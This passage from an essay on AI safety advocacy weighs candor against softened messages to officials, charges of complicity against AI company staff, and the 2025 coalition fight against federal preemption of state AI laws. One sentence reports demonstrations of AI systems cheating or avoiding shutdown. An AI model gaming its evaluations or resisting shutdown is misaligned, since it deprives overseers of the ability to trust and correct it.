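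Telling everyone to stop can harm colleagues in another way. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among AI safety advocates, attacked what he called "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if their rivals carry on, and that employees should quit. Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but thinks the campaign will probably fail. People who care about safety would then have to make AI safe during a race, and he fears that telling them all to leave would ruin this fallback. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), called the need to prepare for failure Alexander's strongest point. But he doubted that moderate demands to stop would do the damage Alexander expected, and thought they might even help the fallback.

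Some advisers hold back because they are unsure. One commenter on Soares's essay, writing from the standpoint of someone who puts the chance of disaster at around 25%, said that many possible futures look worse because of the people demanding a stop. The commenter therefore could not honestly say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what should happen instead. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who called for an end to the Shah's regime and were in some sense right, but did not get the successor they wanted.

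This is a good reason not to demand a halt but a poor reason to avoid mentioning extinction, since telling a minister there is a one-in-four chance of disaster is already alarming. Another commenter noticed that many people in the field privately wish AI development would stop, yet tell outsiders that stopping is naive. One participant admitted to sometimes doing this and planned to say more often that they wished people would not build such systems.

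### Leaving out, changing the frame and misleading

Restraint covers several practices, some much easier to defend than others.

If a committee asks about screening orders for synthetic DNA, an adviser can answer without describing how AI might escape human control, because the committee knows it asked a narrow question. The omission is harder to defend when an official asks what worries the adviser most and the adviser talks only about synthetic DNA.

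Advisers change the frame when they argue for a policy using a reason other than their main one. They might ask for new models to be tested because terrorists could misuse them, while privately caring more about loss of control. This is honest if they also believe the reason they give. Some audiences will accept no other reason. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI will act on its own motives, but accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with it. Someone with this view could support security tests for models. But the misuse frame is little help to an adviser who wants to halt the training of a model that nobody has misused. Leicht's warning that officials will notice an old agenda under a new name also applies.

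An adviser misleads an official by leaving them with a belief that the adviser knows to be false. Soares objects to people who think disaster is likely but tell listeners that even a very small chance would justify action. The statement may be true, but listeners come away thinking that the speaker considers the chance small. The argument can also backfire, because many people have learned to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Flatly denying a belief is worse, and an adviser who favours a ban on superintelligence but tells a senator that they don't want to restrict AI companies is lying.

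Outspoken campaigners can also mislead people. In February 2024 Elmore led a protest at OpenAI after the company changed its usage policy and began working with the Pentagon. She had mistakenly written that OpenAI had changed its charter, a more serious matter, and spent hours correcting this. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, objected to the corrected version too. He said it left out that the work involved open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, so people would think OpenAI was working on military applications. Elmore denied deceiving anyone.

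### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an adviser wants one costly measure, such as a licence requirement for training frontier models. The numbers below are invented.

| Message | Chance of keeping access | Chance of winning the measure, given access | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Candid | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The candid adviser gets half as many meetings as the one who softens the message, but has a better overall chance of success, 6% against 4%. The two would be equal if the candid adviser's chance of winning once inside fell from 15% to 10%, or if the chance of keeping access fell from 40% to about 27%. In general, candor does better when the share of access it preserves is larger than the softened message's chance of winning divided by the candid message's. Here that share is one half and the ratio is one third.

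Soares would call 0.4 too low, since he thinks officials are more willing to hear about extinction than advisers assume. He might also lower the 0.05, because an adviser who describes the danger as modest will struggle to justify a burdensome remedy.

Advocates of restraint dispute the 0.15. One critic asked Soares who would have switched from opposing SB-1047 to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares recalled expecting a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass, although he warned that hindsight might be distorting his memory. He had thought such a bill would matter more if it passed and would improve the public debate even if it failed. His case for it therefore depended on two benefits that the table leaves out.

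The table also leaves out cheap measures, which favour restraint. Suppose that a softened adviser with access has a 0.3 chance of winning something small, such as more staff for CAISI, and a candid adviser with access has a 0.2 chance. Their overall chances are 0.24 and 0.08. If the small measure is worth one eighth as much as the licence requirement, the two advisers come out level:

- Softened: 0.04 + 0.24 × 1/8 = 0.07
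- Candid: 0.06 + 0.08 × 1/8 = 0.07

If extra testing staff are worth more than an eighth as much as a halt, softening is better. This may explain why some advisers disagree even when they expect the same reactions from officials. An adviser who thinks only a halt can prevent extinction will value the staff at far less than an eighth, while one who thinks a good test might catch the dangerous model in time will value them more.

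Most advisers also expect to see the same officials again. In the earlier case, both messages had a 4% chance of winning the costly measure. If each adviser tries once a year for five years, each can expect 0.2 wins. But the adviser who softened the message might lose access if the official discovers what that adviser really thinks. If the chance of this is one in four after each attempt, that adviser's expected wins fall to about 0.12, while the candid adviser's stay at 0.2. The candid adviser might also lose the official's trust, for instance by predicting a disaster that does not come. If that risk were also one in four each year, the two advisers would again have equal expected wins.

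Advisers differ greatly in how much of what they believe is hidden. A staff member who has published essays on extinction conceals very little by discussing only bioweapons in a meeting, because anyone who searches for their name can find the essays. An adviser who has denied holding such views has the most to lose. Soares describes a milder problem, in which an official who has heard only about bioweapons for a year may be exasperated when the same adviser returns to say that everyone is on course to die.

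### How legislators have reacted

Soares's best-known evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. According to Soares, the official replied with much bigger worries, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

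The other guests had clearly misjudged their audience and wasted some of the evening. The story does not show that candor persuades anyone, because the official already held the alarming view. Some people have suggested to Soares that such officials merely say what they think their supporters want to hear. He says in the comments that the guests were surprised, spoke more openly at later meetings and seemed to benefit from it, but he gives no details of those meetings.

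He also counted the responses to his book, which he and Yudkowsky had written without softening the message. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This result is striking, but the sample is very small. Even if it had been random, the result would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. People who praise a book also give up much less than a legislator who votes for a costly law.

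The elected officials are more relevant, and they were more cautious. Most declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote his essay, none would endorse it publicly. This private praise supports his claim that blunt advocates can get a hearing. It does little to support the 0.15 in the example, since a politician who will not publicly endorse a book is unlikely to lead the fight for a licensing law.

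Soares and his friends also interpreted the same public remarks differently. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was committed to a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that he was discussing the real problem. Soares can fairly say that a frightening scenario had reached the vice-president, but the administration's Action Plan that July still aimed to speed up AI development.

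Officials may have become more receptive for reasons unrelated to how advisers spoke. One critic of Soares thought the change in Washington came almost entirely from AI getting better. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023. He thought demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had changed minds at least as much as raw ability had, and that blunt advocates had helped by showing them to members of Congress. If so, he cannot tell how much of the change in minds came from the bluntness and how much from the demonstrations.

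These accounts come from advocates who chose whom to approach and which stories to tell. A group could answer part of the question better by randomly sending congressional offices either a blunt or a softened meeting request and counting the replies. If the true reply rates were 0.4 and 0.8, as in the invented example, about 23 offices in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the difference between a 5% and a 15% chance of winning a measure would take about 140 meetings in each group. Congress has 535 voting members and rarely passes costly AI measures, so nobody is likely to run this second experiment.

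Surveys of voters can test wording on far more people, but they don't measure how it affects legislators. 80,000 Hours says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat the issue as extremely important. A message that makes voters more worried might therefore not lead a senator to act.

### Grace's disagreements and the replies to them

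Some advisers have the opposite fear, that blunt warnings might work too well and bring crude or permanent restrictions. The researcher Katja Grace (2026) disagreed with them on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me*, a quickly written list. She wants the public to understand the costs of letting AI development go unchecked.

She opened by claiming that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Sophisticated people worry about getting the rules exactly right, she wrote, but a bad rule would most likely slow AI down by accident, a tiny harm compared with that of regulating too little. If she is right, an adviser has little reason to tone down a warning for fear of an overreaction.

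The best reply is in Alexander's argument against unilateral stopping, published shortly before Grace's list, that a rule restraining only the careful developers may barely slow AI progress and let someone worse take the lead. Grace's claim is convincing when a rule slows everyone, but less so when rivals can escape it.

Grace also thought it very unlikely that humanity would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again, though she allowed that she might be missing something. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, published on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, which they do partly because it is advancing quickly. A pause would break this cycle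 and frighten the markets, and wolajacy expected an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress, to follow. The essay makes a good case that a short pause could turn into a long one. Its case that the halt could be permanent is weaker, because wolajacy accepts that computer hardware would go on improving, which would make a restart cheaper every year.

Grace's third claim was that involving the public is not very dangerous. She thought some of her acquaintances saw the public as a wild god whom it was safer not to wake. The comparison with Iran in the discussion of Soares's essay is a serious objection to her claim, because people who agree on what to stop may have no control over what replaces it. But advisers who rely on that objection also need to defend the belief that a few officials and companies will handle the danger better without public pressure.

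## The charge of complicity and the replies to it

Advisers who are fully candid with officials can still be accused of complicity for helping them at all. Advocates make this charge most often against people who work for AI companies. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people to "wake up and quit" if they had joined a frontier developer in the hope of influencing it.

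In her post and her replies to readers, she makes three charges: that insiders give material help to a harmful course, that they lend it credibility, and that closeness to the people in charge changes what they believe. Officials and advisers who work with an opportunity-first government can face the same charges. Each charge needs its own evidence, because someone may be guilty of one but not the others.

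### What would count as evidence

Whether an insider has materially helped a company or government depends on what it would have done without them, so it can't be judged from a job title alone. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it easier to sell, but a researcher whose findings the company ignores has helped nobody. Good evidence of material help would be that a model came out sooner, cost less or did more because of the insider's work.

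The charge that insiders lend a company credibility holds only if legislators, investors or recruits trust the company more because the insiders are there, and if the company doesn't deserve that trust. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes job listings that call Anthropic an "AI safety and research company", because such descriptions make companies look more careful than they have been. That is plausible, but a listing doesn't show what its readers concluded. A survey could describe the same company to two groups of congressional staff, mention its safety researchers to only one group, and compare how much regulation each thought necessary.

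Changed beliefs are the hardest to prove. People who join a company probably thought well of it already, and once inside they learn things outsiders don't know, so a change of mind may be due to capture or to learning. A record of their earlier views helps. Jason, a commenter on Elmore's post, suggested that anyone joining should publicly commit to red lines at which they would reverse course, live well below their salary, and keep enough friends outside the company. If the company crosses those lines and the employee stays, critics have better evidence than a guess about motives.

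### Elmore's case against working inside

In 2016 Elmore thought that safety-minded people should join OpenAI, because it was small and they might set its standards. She changed her mind after ChatGPT, because the companies now had a valuable product and a race to win. She argued that one effective altruist who joins a company of 1,000 people with duties to investors will not influence it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She thought OpenAI had proved within two years that its safety teams were expendable, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had used the effective altruists on its board as scapegoats. Anthropic still did safety research, but in her view nothing stopped it from building bigger models.

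She considered silence the greatest harm. Some people keep quiet about AI danger because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Others want a company to hire them one day, need to cooperate with its staff, or defer to friends who work there. This extends the charge of complicity to many people who have never taken a company's money.

One of Elmore's answers weakens the charge of material help. Jason asked what would happen if effective altruists all left the companies at once, and whether their replacements might make things worse. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies, though she thought the safety movement would become clearer and less impotent. Another reader asked why salaries were so high if these people weren't really helping. Will Aldred suggested she meant that they were not helping with safety, though they could still be helping to build lucrative products.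 That is probably the best reading, but it implies that a mass departure would hurt the companies somewhat after all.

Her evidence on changed beliefs is mostly personal observation. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, she described a bank regulator who has an office in the bank, makes friends there and comes to feel that he works for it. She applied this comparison to Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who covers AI companies from outside. By her account, she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping commitments from its safety policy, and he answered that he would when the company, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, had "a minute to breathe". The remark sounds like sympathy for a friend. But Shapira pointed out that Mowshowitz puts the chance of catastrophe at around 70% and regularly says that AI could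 kill everyone, which one would not expect from a captured critic.

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. He answered that working at an AI company can also make someone more credible when they warn the public. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. He accepted that some advocates should keep their distance from the companies, but saw no reason why all of them should. Another commenter, calebp, listed other benefits of working at the companies, including well-resourced safety research, influence over colleagues and the chance to alert governments to wrongdoing. He did not claim that these necessarily outweighed the drawbacks.

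### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). People in Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". They typically consider superintelligence inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes the race because it could end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

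People in both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence divided them. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier developers, and none signed. He also associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines.

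The division is most useful for explaining the charge of lending credibility. If legislators see AI safety advocates as one community, a company that employs some of those advocates may seem to have the support of others who want to stop it. One commenter welcomed the post for breaking up an alliance of people who used the same words but wanted very different things. The commenter did not think people in Camp A were immoral just for holding their position, a milder judgement than Elmore's.

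Others objected to the division into two camps. Raemon, another commenter, thought it captured something real but worried that naming the camps would entrench them and that the title invited polarisation. The division also grouped people who never want superintelligence with those who would accept it once someone can build it safely. Several commenters replied that this difference could wait, because both want the race to stop now. Another commenter, who feared that attempts to stop the race would fail, worked on making AI safe in that event but also supported Camp B.

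Joe Carlsmith is even harder to place. He left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. In his explanation of the move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and said that Anthropic might play an important part in such a disaster. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone, and he supports coordinated limits on AI development. These views are close to Camp B's, though he works for a company in the AI race. His job would therefore mislead people only if they took it as an endorsement, and he wrote the explanation partly to prevent that.

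### Insiders who disagree on the merits

Some insiders do not think they are helping with work they should oppose. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, said in a comment under Tegmark's post that he would not sign the 2025 statement because he disagreed with it. He argued that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on it as opposed to AI in general. He favoured thoughtful regulation, but thought that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, and that safety depends on transparency.

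One reply was that the statement did not mention laws, and that scientists had paused recombinant DNA research in 1975 without them. That does not fully answer Barak, since a voluntary pause also needs some agreement about what to stop. Tegmark answered that experts can settle definitions once there is political will for a ban, as they did with laws against child pornography.

Another commenter had signed the 2023 statement but objected to making superintelligence depend on public support. The commenter wrote that the public had opposed seat-belt laws and the smallpox vaccine, and that both were clearly good.

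Critics can dismiss any insider's disagreement, even a correct one, by attributing it to a company salary. Barak's employer doesn't determine whether his worry about secrecy is right.

Pressure to stay silent is easier to check. Tegmark said that someone at a leading company had told him they would sign if they didn't fear the professional consequences. Barak thought OpenAI staff had nothing to fear, and said that as far as he knew nobody who signed a petition for SB-1047 had faced pushback. Another commenter replied that employees might fear how the company would treat them later. Tegmark invited employees to promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too. If many accepted, that would suggest they had kept quiet out of caution rather than conviction.

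### What public shaming costs

Elmore names the people she criticises. In "The moral critic of the AI industry" in *FOOM Magazine*, she recalls that when Carlsmith announced his move, she wrote one word, "Sellout". She summarised a June 2026 post, "On callouts", by saying that hesitation would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She told Shapira that a polite question only prompts insiders to recite a sophisticated justification, while shame may make them look inside themselves.

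At least one bystander's reaction supports her claim that shaming affects the audience. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for FOOM, had felt some understanding for Carlsmith until her attack made him ask whether he was being too forgiving. There is less evidence that shaming gets employees to quit.

The losses are easier to see. Elmore says that Yudkowsky compared her attacks on company staff to executing prisoners of war, and told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She says the conversation more or less ended their relationship. This is only her account, but falling out with one of the best-known supporters of a ban is a serious loss for a campaign that wants one.

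Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US, welcomed Elmore's moral arguments but objected when she guessed at motives. Elmore had said that Dean Ball, who worked on American AI policy before joining OpenAI, would have preferred a job at Anthropic. Shapira told Elmore that she did not know this, and warned that people who doubted her claims about motives would miss her better points. Elmore replied that companies depend on getting the benefit of the doubt.

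Elmore has also threatened punishment. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines a disaster that humanity survives, followed by a pause and trials of the people responsible. She told Shapira that she was not proposing a particular law, and that prosecutors might forgo prison sentences in return for cooperation. She hopes the prospect of punishment will persuade employees to leave, but employees who expect a pause to lead to their imprisonment also have a reason to fight it.

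### Two jobs and their replacements

The usual defence of a compromised job is that someone less careful would otherwise take it. Elmore calls this the "Anthropic Defense" and compares it to the Nuremberg defendants' plea that they were following orders. She objects that it requires a company only to be slightly better than its worst competitor, and that the people who use it can invent what would happen otherwise. That is a good reason to examine the alternative in each case, but not to ignore it. The defence holds only if the employer would fill the post anyway, the next person would be less careful, and the job leaves room for care to make a difference.

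The defence is fairly strong for a scientist at CAISI who tests whether new models could help someone make a chemical weapon. CAISI cannot easily match industry pay, so if the scientist leaves, a replacement may be worse or may never arrive. A careless tester could miss a dangerous ability that a careful one would find. The scientist also does nothing to make the model more powerful, so the charge of material help mostly fails. The charge better fits a colleague whose job is to protect AI companies from foreign regulation.

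The scientist is more open to the charge of lending credibility, since a company can tell customers that the government tested its model even though CAISI cannot stop a release. Elmore argues that an evaluation not tied to any decision can be almost worse than none, because it gives the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem. The replacement argument does not answer this, since a careful tester reassures people more than a careless one. A better answer would be a case where the tester's warning delayed a release or led the developer to fix the model.

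A government job does not guarantee independent judgement either. Cotton-Barratt thought that people who wanted policy jobs had stronger incentives to keep quiet than people who dealt with AI companies. Government testers also rely on developers for access to unreleased models, and may hope to work for them later. But they have no salary or shares that depend on a company's success.

The charge of material help holds against an engineer who thinks the AI race is dangerous but helps a company train larger models. A growing company may hire every good engineer it can find, so this one probably adds to the staff rather than keeping out someone worse. Managers decide what to train and when to release it, which leaves little room for the engineer's own caution. Staying does little extra harm, but no good, if a replacement would do the job equally well, and it speeds the company up if a replacement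 would do it less well, so neither case gives the engineer a reason to stay.

Safety staff at the same company fall between these cases. Carlsmith believes his background suits him unusually well to shaping how Claude behaves, and a less thoughtful person in his place might do real damage. But a better-behaved Claude is presumably also a better product, so his defence depends on his work reducing the danger by more than it helps Anthropic compete. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also argues that his own work could be worth doing even if the company as a whole were harmful.

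Carlsmith took some precautions to keep his job at Anthropic from biasing his judgement. He had published his main views before joining, and he arranged to need the company's approval only for writing about his work there. He also tried to stay financially independent enough to leave. He accepted that salary, shares and colleagues might still influence him, and said that being unable to write as freely as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

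Companies use the replacement argument for themselves when they say a rival or China would build superintelligence anyway. Carlsmith thinks this is the only viable justification for trying to build it now, and that an enforced agreement among all developers would remove it. A company that relies on the argument should therefore support such an agreement. Elmore accuses the companies of asking for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. Carlsmith was not sure of the details of lobbying by Anthropic, his new employer, but thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company did.

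## Alliances with populist conservatives against federal preemption

Advocates who refuse to work with AI companies or hostile officials still need allies. In 2025, American safety groups fought a proposed federal ban on state AI laws alongside labour unions, child-safety groups, religious conservatives and prominent populists in Trump's own MAGA movement, and Congress dropped the ban twice. But few of these allies were mainly worried about AI escaping human control, and the coalition has not agreed on its own proposal for a federal law.

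### What a ban would have cost each partner

The ban drew so many opponents because it was broad. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) quotes the House text, which would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The ban would have suspended existing laws and blocked new ones, and its sponsors offered no federal rules to replace them.

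Safety groups wanted states to remain able to bind frontier developers by law, while other opponents of preemption wanted to protect quite different laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, explains in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed protections for children and could not act again for two years. Some governors objected to losing the power to legislate. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors told Congress that they supported American AI dominance, but not a provision that stopped states from protecting their citizens.

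The populists distrusted the companies that would benefit from the ban. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* traces the distrust partly to their belief that social media companies had stifled conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called the ban an "AI amnesty" for monopolists.

Some religious conservatives had fears closer to those of the safety groups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf about a belief among evangelicals that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to build something greater than the human mind. People who think this way can oppose superintelligence without estimating the chance of extinction. But even the religious partners disagreed about the AI race.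 A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to accelerate responsibly rather than slow down.

### From the House text to the 99 to 1 vote

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium in 2024. Its supporters argued that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, later counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about productivity and how fast businesses would adopt AI.

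Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea, and House Republicans wrote it into Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans, with 53 seats, could pass the ban without Democratic votes. The House approved the package in May. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had voted for it without knowing about the ban, and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it.

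Senate rules keep most matters unrelated to the budget out of these bills. Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal grants, which backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The new money at stake was $500 million for AI deployment, but opponents warned that states could also lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, which might worry senators who cared about rural internet but had no strong view on AI.

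Opposition grew through June. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists objections from legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democratic senators wanted to remove the ban, so its opponents needed only a few Republicans. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised on Bannon's podcast to get the ban out of the bill.

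On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Later that night, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis arguing that the new text might not protect the laws she wanted to save. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday and warned that Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists.

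Nguyen reconstructs the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Most people thought the ban would survive, but Davis, who considered the compromise worse than the original, called Bannon at about eight that morning and asked for the first hour of his podcast, *War Room*. Davis says that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her and she did not need to compromise. Around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had abandoned the deal. She confirmed it two hours later, and at nine she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the ban entirely.

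Cruz might still have won with Trump's help. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* quotes Cruz as saying Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement". Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse it publicly at one in the morning, which would have given wavering Republicans a reason to hold firm. Davis had urged Trump and his aides to stay out of it, and Trump made no statement. At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

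The final vote makes the fight look far more one-sided than it was. In Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Neil Chilson, a policy commentator Mowshowitz often disagrees with, explains that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. Chilson thought the real margin was very close. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the Senate to a 50–50 split, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave the opponents a majority.

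### What the safety groups contributed

Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also said that events had gone much as the two men described. But Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal, and Blackburn blamed "problems with the language". Her explanation fits the legal analysis better than the telephone campaign, though a senator would rather cite a drafting problem than admit that she feared a podcaster. Probably both mattered, but nobody outside her office can say how much each did.

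The governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and populists would have opposed the ban without the safety groups. Many had their own reasons and far better access to Republican senators. But Blackburn had accepted a compromise despite their objections, and someone had to show her within about a day that it might not do what she wanted. Other lawyers could have spotted the problem, but perhaps not in time. The safety groups' best claim to credit is that they supplied this expertise when one vote was decisive. Transformer also credits Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) with building the coalition that spread the warning.

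Senators had not necessarily accepted the case for preventing catastrophe. Blackburn was ready to suspend state laws on extreme risks for five years as long as children and musicians kept their protections. Transformer concluded that the outcome was more a win for opponents of Big Tech than for AI safety, and that a moratorium limited to laws like SB-1047 would probably have passed. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned existential risk during the fight, although he presumed it had influenced people in the background.

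### The defense bill and the partners' methods

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, when they considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as essential. Insurance Journal (2025) described a powerful coalition of tech companies behind the attempt, and Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* says that David Sacks led a late push from the White House. Trump, who had stayed silent in July, publicly demanded a single federal standard.

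Opponents of preemption reused the tactics that had worked in the summer. MacKenzie says in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that more than 290 state lawmakers signed a joint letter to Congress. Faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent separate letters. This meant that a pastor did not have to endorse a union's view of the economy or a researcher's estimate of extinction risk, and each group could write to the legislators most likely to listen to it. ARI also pointed the public to an online list of opponents, so that a hesitant Republican could see who else had spoken out.

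State officials were especially useful because they could say from experience which laws a ban would remove, and the Republicans among them could defend state power without sounding hostile to Trump. Conservative media carried the argument to voters a safety group would struggle to reach. Hawley spoke on the Christian conservative programme "Washington Watch" about deepfake pornography, child traffickers and the states' role as laboratories, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI had also run advertisements aimed at both the left and the right.

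Polls also suggested that opposing the ban was unlikely to offend a Republican senator's own voters. UnHerd (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. But the survey didn't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue, which was the weakness Leicht had found in public support for safety rules.

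On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, announced that preemption would not go into the defense bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted this as the White House's second big defeat on AI in Congress that year. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited a movement of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers. His claim is plausible, but the evidence for the safety groups' own influence is weaker than in July, because there was no public vote and Republican leaders had already seen how the same proposal could hurt their party.

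### Executive Order 14365 and the March 2026 framework

Trump then pursued preemption without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the laws that conflicted with national policy. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband funding. Cruz had lost support in June over the threat to broadband money, but the executive order did not need a Senate vote.

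The order could make a state law expensive to defend even if it could not displace the law by itself. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons to change its law, but the litigation did not depend on a vote in Congress, which is what the coalition was built to influence.

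The White House also put pressure on friendly states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed a bill that addressed both of the alliance's main concerns. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, required those with popular chatbots to publish plans to protect children as well, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since they had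 other things to consider, but it does show that defying the White House did not end his career.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that Trump had requested in the order. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome" national standard (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* stresses that these recommendations were not binding. Protecting children is the first of the seven objectives listed in EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*. This made the framework a better offer to the alliance's child-safety wing than the bare ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025.

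Blackburn had published her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act", two days earlier. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) called it the clearest example of how Congress could turn the framework into law. But the draft differed from the White House on copyright and developers' liability, and proposed repealing Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post (Alston & Bird, 2026).

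Blackburn's position on the draft was consistent with what she had said when she left the deal with Cruz, that Congress should not block state laws until it passed federal ones, such as her Kids Online Safety Act. She opposed a ban that gave her nothing in return, and the draft gave her a lot. Other partners may make similar bargains. A safety group that has nothing of its own in the final text could then see its former allies vote for preemption.

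### What the populists say they want

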